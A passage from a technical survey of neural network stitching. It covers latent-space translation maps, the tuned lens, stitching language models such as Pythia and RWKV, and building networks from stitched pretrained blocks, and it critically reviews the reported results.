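Neither change improved accuracy much on its own. Learned anchors hardly helped with cosine similarity, and whitening with random anchors often did worse than cosine similarity. The method uses 300 anchors but needs many more pairs. On CIFAR-100, performance levelled off only at 5,000 to 10,000 paired support points, or 10% to 20% of the training set. Pairs are easy to get when both networks can process the same photographs, but for two languages they would require thousands of translated texts.

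### Fitting the map from pairs

With enough pairs, one can skip the relative coordinates and fit a map from the sender's space to the receiver's. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, do this with about as many pairs as the encodings have dimensions. They pad the shorter vectors with zeros if the lengths differ, standardise each coordinate using the anchors' means and standard deviations, fit the map, and undo the standardisation on the receiver's side. They compare four ways of fitting:

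- *Affine*: a matrix and a constant vector, found by gradient descent.
- *Linear*: a matrix alone, found by least squares.
- *Orthogonalised linear*: the least-squares matrix, then converted to an orthogonal one.
- *Orthogonal*: the best orthogonal matrix, found by Procrustes analysis.

Procrustes analysis has an exact solution. Let the rows of $A$ be the sender's anchor encodings and the rows of $B$ the receiver's. The singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$ is $U S V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal. The orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings $AQ$ closest to $B$ is $UV^\top$.

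Direct translation is very close to direct matching. Both fit the receiver's activations without labels and leave the receiver frozen. But direct matching gives both networks the same input, while direct translation can pair different inputs, such as an article's text and its photograph. Maiorca and colleagues also want to reuse models, not measure how alike they are. Unlike relative representations, direct translation lets the receiver keep its original decoder. However, it needs a separate map for every ordered pair of networks, as ordinary stitching does, although each map takes little computation.

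The table gives average accuracies over many pairs of pretrained encoders. The decoders are support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier.

| Dataset | No stitching | Relative | Affine | Linear | Orthogonalised linear | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
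| Question types (TREC) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The comparison with relative representations probably overstates the new method's advantage. Relative stitching scores only 0.36 on question-type classification here, whereas Moschella and colleagues reported an average of about 0.76, though with fewer encoders and different decoders.

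Moschella concludes from the strong orthogonal results that pretrained encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal map. But the orthogonal map may also do better partly because it overfits the anchors less. Every orthogonal matrix is also linear, so the linear fit must come at least as close to the anchors, yet it classifies worse. A least-squares map between 768-dimensional spaces has 768 unknowns for each output coordinate. With about 768 anchors, it can reproduce nearly all of them exactly, including their noise, and so do badly on new inputs. The orthogonal map has about half as many free parameters.

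Maiorca and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders from different seeds and used 1,000 anchors to fit maps between their 500-dimensional codes. On MNIST, the cosine between translated and true codes was 0.94 for the affine map, 0.92 for the linear one and 0.90 for the orthogonal one, which is evidence that the autoencoders differ by more than an orthogonal map. Reconstruction error fell from 0.14 without a map to 0.02 with any of the three.

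Maiorca and colleagues also stitched encoders of news articles to classifiers of news photographs, and vice versa, pairing each article with its photograph. Some image classifiers did better on translated text than on the images they had trained on. The text presumably contains more information about an article's topic than the photograph does, so a negative stitching penalty here reflects more informative input rather than similar representations.

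### Inverting the receiver's anchors

The inverse relative projection of 2024 needs no fitting between the two spaces and still works with the receiver's original decoder. Let $\hat{A}_f$ and $\hat{A}_g$ be the matrices whose rows are the sender's and the receiver's anchor vectors, centred and scaled to length 1, and let $u$ be a new sender encoding treated the same way. Its relative representation is $\hat{A}_f u$. If the receiver's relative coordinates would be the same, its own encoding $v$ satisfies $\hat{A}_g v = \hat{A}_f u$, so

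$$v = \hat{A}_g^{+} \hat{A}_f u,$$

where $\hat{A}_g^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\hat{A}_g$. A network that joins later needs only its own anchor vectors to exchange encodings with all the others.

The formula requires the map to be orthogonal. Suppose the anchors span the space and the receiver's encodings are the sender's multiplied by an invertible matrix $B$. Ignoring the rescaling, $\hat{A}_g = \hat{A}_f B^\top$, and the formula gives $v = (B^\top)^{-1} u$. This equals $Bu$ for every $u$ only if $B$ is orthogonal. A least-squares fit would recover $B$ even if it were not orthogonal.

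The method also replaces each encoding's length with one typical for the receiver. Maiorca and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to a classifier, because rescaling the input mostly changes the classifier's confidence rather than its choice of class. In their tests, small networks with ReLU or tanh units kept their accuracy when the input's scale changed, as did the internal layers of RoBERTa.

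To stabilise the inverse, they averaged the results from eight separately pruned sets of anchors. Stitching reduced mean accuracy from 0.95 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, from 0.82 to 0.62 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.87 to 0.73 on question types. These drops are larger than those with the 2023 orthogonal maps, although the encoders and classifiers were not identical.

Uneven embeddings also make another of their results look stronger than it is. When they translated the encodings of Spanish, French and Japanese sentences into an English model's space, the cosine with the encoding of the matching English sentence averaged 0.97. But even the encodings of two different sentences had an average cosine of 0.93.

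### Stitching reinforcement-learning agents

*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies semantic alignment to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In the game CarRacing, an agent sees images of a track and must drive round it. The researchers split each agent into an encoder, made up of its convolutional layers, and a controller, which turns the encoding into actions. They trained agents with different backgrounds, a more distant camera or altered tasks, such as driving slowly. They then joined encoders and controllers that had never trained together.

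No ready-made pairs exist for such games, so the researchers made them. They either recoloured the images or replayed the same actions in two versions of the game with the same random seed, so that the car was in the same place in both. *R3L* (2024) instead used relative representations, which requires agents trained on relative coordinates. The table gives average scores for some combinations.

| Encoder trained with | Controller trained with | No map | Relative representations | Fitted map |
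|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green background | Green background, another seed | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Red background | Blue background | 22 | 803 | 809 |
| Green background | Slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 |
| Distant camera | Green background | 152 | 527 | 714 |
| Distant camera | Task variant "no idle" | 349 | 673 | 626 |

The fitted map scored higher than relative representations in 20 of the 24 combinations, though often by less than the spread between runs. The gains were clearest with slow driving and the distant camera, but the slow-driving scores varied widely (764 with a standard deviation of 287). Ricciardi and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of agents trained as a whole.

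In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the stitched agents did better than direct plugging but much worse than intact agents. Some failed badly and pulled the average down. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a small error in the map can push a landing off course and cause a crash. An agent may need a more accurate map than a classifier does, because its mistakes affect what it sees next.

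### The experimenter supplies the pairs

All these methods start from pairs that someone has declared to correspond. Maiorca builds his thesis on the idea that correspondence reveals the geometry that independently trained networks share. But the pairs can also impose a relationship. If a colour network and a digit network both form tight clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length, an orthogonal map can send the colours to the digits in any order. Procrustes analysis then makes the digit decoder classify red as 0 or as 1, depending on which the experimenter paired with red, so the map's success does not show whether the networks use the same information.

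This matters less when both networks process the same photographs, because pairing a photograph with itself assumes nothing questionable. If a map fitted on 1,000 photographs also sends each of thousands of new ones to its own counterpart, the networks must share structure beyond the classes, which correct class labels alone would not show. Among the experiments here, the bootstrapped word vectors come closest to such a test. Researchers supplied 15 pairs, used the geometry of the spaces to find the other 285, and could then match nearly every word to its counterpart. A separate line of work tries to translate between embedding spaces without any pairs.

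## Stitching language models through the residual stream

Most of the evidence on stitching so far comes from image classifiers. In these, the connector often has to resize a grid, and it can pair clusters arbitrarily because there are only a few classes. Transformer language models differ in both respects. All their blocks share one running vector per token, the residual stream, and they predict the next token from tens of thousands of possibilities.

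### One vector per token

Let $r^{\ell}_t$ be the vector for token $t$ after block $\ell$. Each block adds its output to this vector:

$$r^{\ell}_t = r^{\ell-1}_t + F_\ell\big(r^{\ell-1}_1, \dots, r^{\ell-1}_t\big).$$

$F_\ell$ includes attention, the only operation that moves information from one token to another. After the last block, a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turn each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A cut between two blocks therefore crosses only one vector per token, and this vector has the same width at every depth.

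The usual connector treats each token alike:

$$T(r_t) = A\,r_t + b.$$

If both models have a width of 4,096, $A$ and $b$ together have about 16.8 million parameters, or 0.24% of a model with 6.9 billion.

The stitching penalty is the rise in next-token loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The exponential of this loss is the perplexity, so a penalty of 0.69 nats doubles the perplexity. The other common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact receiver's probabilities $g_v(x)$ and the hybrid's $h_v(x)$, summed over the tokens $v$ of the vocabulary:

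$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_v g_v(x) \ln \frac{g_v(x)}{h_v(x)}\Big].$$

A hybrid that reproduces the sender's predictions can match the receiver's loss while predicting different words. This difference raises the KL divergence but not the loss penalty.

### Widths, tokenisers, positions and outliers

A rectangular matrix can join models of different widths, but it loses information if the sending model's vectors are wider. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected several families of language models through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. Mapping a model's activations into this space and back recovered about 99% of the variance for four models of that width or less, but only 77% for OLMo-2-7B, whose width is 4,096.

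Differences between tokenisers are a harder obstacle. If one model splits "unhelpful" into two tokens and another into three, their vectors don't correspond one to one, and a token-wise connector can't produce the right number of vectors. Most studies avoid this by choosing models that share a tokeniser. Kim and colleagues instead used only positions where every tokeniser ends a token, so that the last vector in each model reflects the same text. Such positions are common, and at least 99.8% of the token boundaries shared by four of their main models were also boundaries for the fifth.

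Models also encode word order differently. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream before the first block. Many newer models instead rotate vectors inside the attention step and add no position vector to the stream. When one of these models is stitched into a model like GPT-2, a connector that treats every token alike can't supply the missing positions, so the receiving model may get input unlike any it was trained on.

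A few coordinates of the stream can be very large. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the fourth layer of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance of the activations. This affects direct matching most. If two coordinates have a variance of 1,000 and a thousand others have a variance of 1, a connector that gets only the first two right explains two thirds of the variance but loses the other thousand coordinates. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues standardise each coordinate and then whiten the activations before fitting.

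### Maps between depths of one model

Stitching a model to itself at two different depths avoids most of these obstacles, because the width, tokeniser and positional scheme are the same. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, did this with direct matching. For every pair of layers $i < j$, they fitted a matrix that predicts the later vector from the earlier one, using one randomly chosen token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. The matrix replaces all the blocks between $i$ and $j$. They compared it with the identity map, which passes the earlier vector on unchanged.

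Yom Din and colleagues mainly tested a 48-block GPT-2 and BERT, which fills in missing words. The matrix approximated later layers better than the identity did throughout both networks. When they jumped straight from GPT-2's early layers to the output, the hybrid's top guess for the next token matched the intact model's 28% to 45% of the time. The matrix beat the identity by more than 20 points until layer 44. For BERT, the identity almost never gave the right word from the first ten layers. They also checked BERT's five best guesses by hand at every layer for 50 sentences. They judged 85.4% of the matrix's guesses grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8% of the identity's.

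They then alternated real blocks with matrices in a 24-block GPT-2, and some of these schemes matched the intact model's top prediction more often than a single jump to the end did. The output of an early transformer layer can therefore work at least partly as input to a much later one, whereas such stitches mostly failed in image networks. This difference is unsurprising given the equation above, because skipping a block in a residual stream omits only one addition.

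The tuned lens is a connector of the same kind with a different training signal. It reads a prediction out of an intermediate layer $\ell$ by

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big[A_\ell\, r^{\ell} + b_\ell\big]\, W_U,$$

where Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. In the notation for stitched models, the sender is the network up to layer $\ell$, the connector is the translator, and the receiver is all that follows the last block $L$:

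$$g_{>L} \circ T_\ell \circ g_{\le \ell}, \qquad T_\ell(r) = A_\ell\, r + b_\ell.$$

Belrose and colleagues themselves point out this relation to stitching. They train each translator to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction, so the training is task-loss matching with the receiver's probabilities as the target. When $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, the formula becomes the older logit lens, which is a stitch with no connector.

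The logit lens systematically gives some tokens too much or too little probability. In GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, its average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's average final prediction at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart. The identity fails because the omitted blocks add a vector whose average isn't zero, and because the covariance of the activations drifts with depth. The vector $b_\ell$ can replace that average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can partly correct the drift. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias and a lower perplexity than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

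A translator also works fairly well at nearby layers it was not trained on. In Pythia 12B, the extra loss from using it at a different layer was smaller when the two layers' covariances were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). The extra loss was larger when a translator trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions was used on a layer without them than in the reverse case.

Since the translators learn from the model's output, they could in principle learn to do some of the computation that the omitted blocks perform. To test whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's own activations. Removing these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

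### Skipping, swapping and repeating blocks

Transformers tolerate some rearrangement of their blocks without a connector. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the blocks of frozen models, mainly Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks, and tested them on five benchmarks. Skipping one block or swapping it with its neighbour did little harm, except among the first and last few blocks. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that language models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy after such edits, and that models with more blocks were more robust.

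Sun and colleagues then edited long stretches of middle blocks. Running the blocks in random order did less damage than reversing them. Reversing them did less damage than feeding them all the same input and averaging their outputs, which in turn did less damage than leaving them out. Replacing every middle block with a copy of the centre one did the most damage, quickly reducing performance to guessing. Nearly all the edits hurt performance most on mathematical word problems, and much less on commonsense questions.

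So the middle blocks appear to share a coordinate system but perform different computations in it. An identity connector between blocks 12 and 16 of one model can therefore have a small penalty even if the blocks it bypasses compute something that no other block does.

Similar activations at neighbouring depths are also largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that every block adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the earlier ones. After $i$ blocks the stream has a length proportional to $\sqrt{i}$, and for $i < j$

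$$\cos(r^i, r^j) = \frac{i}{\sqrt{i}\,\sqrt{j}} = \sqrt{\frac{i}{j}}.$$

If each block adds an unrelated update of the same size to the residual stream, the vectors after blocks 20 and 24 have a cosine of 0.91. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) derives the corresponding result for CKA. Its measure of effective depth would be $2L/(L+1)$ for $L$ blocks with unrelated updates, so it would stay below 2 however deep the model. Actual models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 blocks had values between 1.15 and 2.30. A low value is therefore not direct evidence that a model wastes its depth.

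A hybrid's loss should be compared with that of the receiver with the same blocks removed. If removing three middle blocks raises the receiver's loss by 0.1 nats, and replacing them with another model's layers also raises it by 0.1 nats, the result gives no evidence about the other model. A small increase in loss at one depth also doesn't identify which sender layer corresponds to the receiver's, since the layers on either side would probably have done nearly as well.

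### Fine-tuned versions and different sizes

Two versions of one model are the easiest pair to join. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the transferred translators were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than translators trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning evidently left most of the coordinates unchanged.

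*Represented but misread* (2026) stitched base and fine-tuned checkpoints of two open models, Apertus and OLMo 2, to find where post-training changes a model's judgements. All the hybrids wrote fluent text, with perplexities of 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. The early layers of one checkpoint were enough to carry its different judgements into the other. The paper cautions that this shows only that the early layers' output is sufficient for the difference, not that those layers compute it.

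Models of different sizes need a trained connector. *Patchscopes* (2024), an early test, used affine maps to insert a smaller model's activations into a larger model of the same family. The larger model's top prediction agreed with the target in up to 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Inserting the activations at an early layer, which leaves most of the larger model's blocks to process them, worked best.

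Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how much stitching increased next-token loss. They used one pair of models from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. In each pair, they fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the larger model's layer with the highest SVCCA score. SVCCA reduces both sets of activations to their main directions and averages the correlations between the best-matched directions. The chosen layers weren't always at the same relative depth, and the middle of Pythia 70M was matched with a point about a third of the way through Pythia 160M.

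They trained two affine maps together, $T_\uparrow$ from the smaller model to the larger and $T_\downarrow$ back again. With $a$ and $b$ as the two models' activations for the same token, the loss is

$$\lVert T_\uparrow(a) - b\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(b) - a\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a)) - a\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b)) - b\rVert^2,$$

averaged over coordinates. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction. The other two push the maps to undo each other, and $\alpha = 1$ worked best. Chen and colleagues chose not to train on the next-token loss because that would mean sending gradients back through half of each model. The training data were 180,000 samples of web text.

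The table gives next-token losses in nats on web text held out from training. The last column is the hybrid's loss minus the receiver's.

| Sender → receiver | Intact sender | Intact receiver | Hybrid | Stitching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
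| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids' performance as close to that of the intact models and conclude that the smaller model limits it. The first claim is generous because a penalty of 0.92 nats multiplies the perplexity by 2.5. The second holds only for GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, where the hybrid's loss almost equals the small model's own. In the other five rows, the hybrid does clearly worse than either parent. No larger sender improves a smaller receiver, whereas Bansal and colleagues improved weaker image networks by stitching better-trained ones into them. The penalties are upper bounds, however, because a connector trained on the next-token loss might have done better.

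They also report round trips, in which an activation is mapped to the other model's space and straight back. Round trips from the smaller model raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of shared representations, because the other model's blocks never run and the maps are trained to invert each other. Any one-to-one embedding of the small space in the large one would pass this test. The maps are mainly meant for moving probes, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder dictionaries between models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also use affine maps to steer large models with vectors found in small ones.

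### RWKV joined to Pythia

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined a transformer, a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, to a recurrent model, RWKV-4-Raven-7B. A recurrent model carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. The pair was favourable because both models have 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and the same tokeniser, and both were first trained on the same collection of text.

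The connector, called an adapter, has an encoder and a decoder for each model, each with one nonlinear layer, and a latent space that both models share. The same adapter is used for all 32 layers. It is trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the latent space and to map both models' activations for the same token to nearly the same latent vector. Training uses neither labels nor the next-token loss. The training text was 2,075 short sequences from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses.

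The table gives perplexities on Alpaca and WikiText (Wikipedia articles) for hybrids cut after the fifth block. The affine connector in the fourth row was fitted to activations separately for each kind of text.

| Model | Alpaca | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone | 3.42 | 11.33 |
| Pythia alone | 5.19 | 16.22 |
| Pythia → RWKV, adapter | 3.85 | 45.00 |
| Pythia → RWKV, affine | 3.86 | 21.73 |
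| RWKV → Pythia, adapter | 6.40 | 93.87 |

With the adapter, the stitching penalty for Pythia feeding RWKV is 0.12 nats on Alpaca and 1.38 nats on Wikipedia. Even the affine connector fitted on Wikipedia text has a penalty of 0.65 nats on Wikipedia. Testing only on Alpaca instructions would have made the two models look nearly interchangeable at this cut.

The choice of connector changes the conclusion about compatibility only when RWKV feeds Pythia. On multiple-choice science questions, replacing the adapter with an affine map lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points in that direction, but changed it by at most 3.4 points when Pythia fed RWKV.

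Kotama and colleagues also compared the hybrids with an early exit, in which Pythia's output stage reads the answer from the sender's last vector. This shows how much of a hybrid's score could come from the sender alone. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing gives about 25%, while intact RWKV scores 61.8% and intact Pythia 65.3%.

| Pythia blocks before the cut | Pythia → RWKV | Pythia, early exit |
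|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 26.8% |
| 25 | 59.6% | 57.5% |

Pythia has no usable answer after five blocks, so the 27 RWKV blocks must have computed nearly all of the answer. That is good evidence that RWKV can use Pythia's activations, but at that depth they may encode little more than which words occurred and in what order. After 25 blocks, the gain from the seven RWKV blocks is within the range of chance, so that score is almost no evidence about compatibility.

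The two models' layers did not tend to match by depth. Fitted linear maps predicted nearly any layer of one from any layer of the other, with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.62 to 0.94, and the layer with the same number was the best match in only 3 of 32 cases. These scores are inflated because Kotama and colleagues tested the maps on the same data they used to fit them. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), by contrast, linear maps from a shallower transformer to a deeper one worked best between layers at the same relative depth. Both results may be right, since the second compares two models of the same kind.

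### Different tokenisers

Kim and colleagues joined models with different tokenisers, including Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2. Each model has its own linear encoder and decoder, and all the models share two small nonlinear networks that define the shared space. The researchers trained four of the models together on 1.42 million matched positions, then froze the space and fitted OLMo 2 to it.

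To test a stitch, they translated the sender's vector for the last token, inserted it halfway through the receiver, and let the receiver's remaining blocks predict the next token. The hybrid's top prediction agreed with the intact receiver's in 72% to 88% of cases. In every direction, this was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points higher than the agreement between the two intact models. With a Llama model as sender and a Qwen model as receiver, the hybrid generated text identifying itself as Qwen.

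Two features make this test easier than ordinary stitching. First, only the last token's vector comes from the sender, so the receiver's later blocks can presumably still use its own vectors for all the earlier tokens. For this reason, Kim and colleagues call it a functional test, not full-sequence stitching. Second, they screened candidate models by testing whether a linear map from the candidate to Llama 3.2 could pick out the matching text among 4,096 options. Candidates scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. The results therefore hold for compatible models, and not all models are compatible, at least under a linear map.

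An affine map's constant term can also produce a misleading score. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) trained maps between language models that had each learned a single language. The researchers inserted one model's activations for a question about a capital city into another model and measured the change in the probability of that capital's name. The affine map shifted the probabilities uniformly rather than favouring the right city, so they used an orthogonal map instead. Testing the hybrid with mismatched cities exposes this problem, which a single average would hide.

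### Fifty thousand outputs instead of ten

Smith and colleagues showed that a connector can map a few class clusters to wherever the receiving network needs them, whatever the clusters are based on. Whether this can also happen with next-token prediction is an open question. Chen, Kotama, Kim and their colleagues all trained their connectors on activations, so their experiments don't settle what a connector trained on next-token prediction could do.

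Counting dimensions suggests that arbitrary re-routing is much harder in language models. An affine connector between two $d$-dimensional spaces can place at most $d+1$ cluster centres freely. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 4,097 centres, or about 8% of the vocabulary. Those placements determine where the connector sends the remaining centres, which end up in the right positions only if the two models already arrange their tokens alike.

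McNeely-White and colleagues' proof for the last layer fails for the same reason. To reproduce the sender's scores, the connector $M$ must satisfy $C_B M = C_A$, where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two models' unembedding matrices, each with 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The proof requires the rows of $C_B$ to be linearly independent, which is impossible with more rows than columns. A solution exists only if every column of $C_A$ is a linear combination of the columns of $C_B$, which would itself be a substantial similarity between the models.

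A classifier's activations only have to produce one label, but in a language model, attention also uses each token's vector to help predict later tokens. If a connector preserved only the information needed to predict the next word, the receiver's later blocks would lose information about the text so far.

The protection is weaker than the 8% suggests, though, because some tokens are much more common than others. The 4,097 most frequent tokens make up most of ordinary text, so a connector that worked only for those could still lower the loss substantially. The dimension count also doesn't limit a connector with a nonlinear layer, such as Kotama and colleagues' adapter.

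The more serious gap is that many outputs constrain a model's answers but not how it reaches them. Two models might both continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", one because "Eiffel" and "Paris" often occur together and the other because of the sentence's grammar. These cues nearly always agree on ordinary text, so a connector fitted on ordinary text would align them, just as the coloured backgrounds aligned with the digits. Near the output, the stream may contain little beyond the coming prediction, so a good stitch there might show only that the models predict alike, which their intact outputs would show without stitching.

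Smith and colleagues' controls could be applied directly to language models. One could stitch a model to itself with the vocabulary randomly permuted in the connector's training targets, which should fail for an affine connector, according to the dimension count. One could also replace the sender with noise clustered by next token. Neither control would test whether the models use the same cues. That would require testing the hybrid on sentences where the cues disagree, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not in". Kotama and colleagues' Wikipedia test is a step in that direction, since the penalty there was more than ten times the penalty on instructions. But it changed the topic, style and vocabulary all at once, so it doesn't show which cues the hybrid relied on.

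## Building working networks out of stitched parts

Tens of thousands of trained networks are free to download, and reusing their parts takes far less computation than training new networks. Several groups have therefore used stitching to build new networks rather than to compare existing ones. Their results are still evidence about compatibility, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the hybrid they trained after joining the parts.

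### Reassembling blocks from thirty networks

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Model Reassembly*, collected 30 sets of pretrained weights for 21 image architectures, both convolutional networks and transformers. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, photographs of wild species or X-rays. In a small trial, the researchers joined the first two stages of a ResNet-50 trained on species to the last two stages of one trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned the hybrid on CIFAR-100. It reached 85.3% accuracy, against 82.6% and 84.7% for the two original networks, which suggested that mixing networks could help.

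The full method starts by cutting every network into four consecutive blocks, none more than about 20% larger than a quarter of the network. The cuts should produce blocks that can replace one another, so Yang and colleagues needed a measure of interchangeability. Blocks from different networks expect inputs of different shapes, which rules out feeding them the same vector. Two blocks $B$ and $B'$ count as alike if similar inputs lead to similar outputs:

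$$S(B, B') = s(X, X') + s\big(B(X), B'(X')\big).$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are the activations that enter the two blocks for the same pictures, and $s$ is linear CKA. The algorithm shifts the boundaries between neighbouring blocks to raise the similarity within groups, and reassigns each block to the group whose most typical member it most resembles. The researchers ran it from 200 random starts and kept the best result. The groups mostly followed depth, so the first blocks of the various networks were grouped together.

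A new network takes one block from each group, one for each of the four positions, and must stay under a limit on parameters and arithmetic operations. For each limit, Yang and colleagues drew 500 random candidates and scored them without training. Each picture in a batch gets a binary code that records which of the candidate's features are positive. In the usual version of this score, the entry $K_{ab}$ of a matrix $K$ is the number of features on which the codes of pictures $a$ and $b$ agree, and the score is $\log \det K$. With two pictures and four features, identical codes give

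$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = 0,$$

the worst possible result, while codes that differ in two places give

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = 12.$$

The score is higher for networks that respond differently to different pictures, and it has no term for how well the blocks fit together. Scoring the candidates took 0.23 GPU-days, while training 25 of them took 135 GPU-days.

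Yang and colleagues joined blocks of different widths with 1×1 convolutions and trained the best combinations on ImageNet in two ways. They either froze the blocks and trained only the connectors and the final classifier, or trained every weight. The table gives top-1 accuracy for both, alongside the best network of similar size that they trained from scratch.

| Parameter limit | Blocks frozen, 100 epochs | All weights trained, 100 epochs | All weights trained, 300 epochs | Best network trained from scratch |
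|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 41.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| 30 million | 60.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 50 million | 72.0% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| 90 million | 78.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |

The paper's abstract reports 78.6% "without fine-tuning", but this hybrid's connectors and classifier were trained on ImageNet's labels for 100 epochs. It is also the most favourable of the four cases. At the smallest size, unfreezing the blocks added 35.7 points, so most of that hybrid's accuracy came from retraining blocks that didn't work well together when frozen. The smallest and largest frozen hybrids had similar numbers of trained parameters, 1.02 million and 1.27 million, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference. Width may matter, as Csiszárik and colleagues found that wider networks are easier to stitch.

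Grouping the blocks by similarity helped only modestly. At the 50-million limit, the frozen hybrid built from grouped blocks scored 72.0%. When the researchers cut the networks at random and let the search assemble the blocks in any order, it still found a hybrid that scored 70.5%. Depth made a large difference in another experiment, which replaced late stages of a ResNet-50 with blocks from other networks. Frozen hybrids reached 70% or more when the replacement came from the corresponding depth. The search over random cuts may have done well because it avoided the worst orderings.

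### Seventy-one networks in one

Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023), in *Stitchable Neural Networks*, wanted a single network that could change its speed while in use, for instance to suit both fast and slow phones. Their base models were three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer with 12 blocks at every size, all trained on ImageNet. A hybrid runs the first blocks of one size and the remaining blocks of the next size up. Some hybrids differ only in where they switch. Including the three base models, there are 71 networks in all.

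Each connector is a matrix that starts from the least-squares fit on 100 pictures. Each training step then picks one of the 71 networks at random and updates all of its weights, in both the blocks and the connector. The networks learn from the labels and from a stronger network's predictions. Training the set took 50 epochs and about 110 GPU-hours. Including 300 epochs for each of the three base models, the total is 950 epochs, compared with 21,300 for training 71 networks separately. Because the networks share blocks, the whole set has 118 million parameters, compared with 2,630 million for 71 separate networks.

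| Blocks used | Pictures per second | Accuracy within the set | Accuracy when trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tiny | 2,839 | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| 6 tiny, 6 small | 1,963 | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| 12 small | 1,458 | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| 6 small, 6 base | 828 | 81.5% | Training failed |
| 3 small, 9 base | 679 | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| 12 base | 577 | 81.9% | 81.8% |

Accuracy rises fairly smoothly as larger blocks replace smaller ones, so a user can choose almost any speed between the extremes. But joint training also changed the base models. The tiny DeiT lost 1.5 points of accuracy, presumably because its blocks also had to serve as the early layers of hybrids.

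Three of Pan and colleagues' side experiments are relevant to compatibility. Least-squares connectors worked well for some hybrids but not others. Training only the connectors, with the blocks frozen, was also promising for only some hybrids. Joint training from random weights collapsed within ten epochs. Pretraining the blocks was therefore essential, but many of them needed further training before they worked well together.

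Stitching from a smaller sender to a larger receiver gave steadier results than the reverse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when a connector compresses wide activations to fit a narrower network.

### New tasks and a language model

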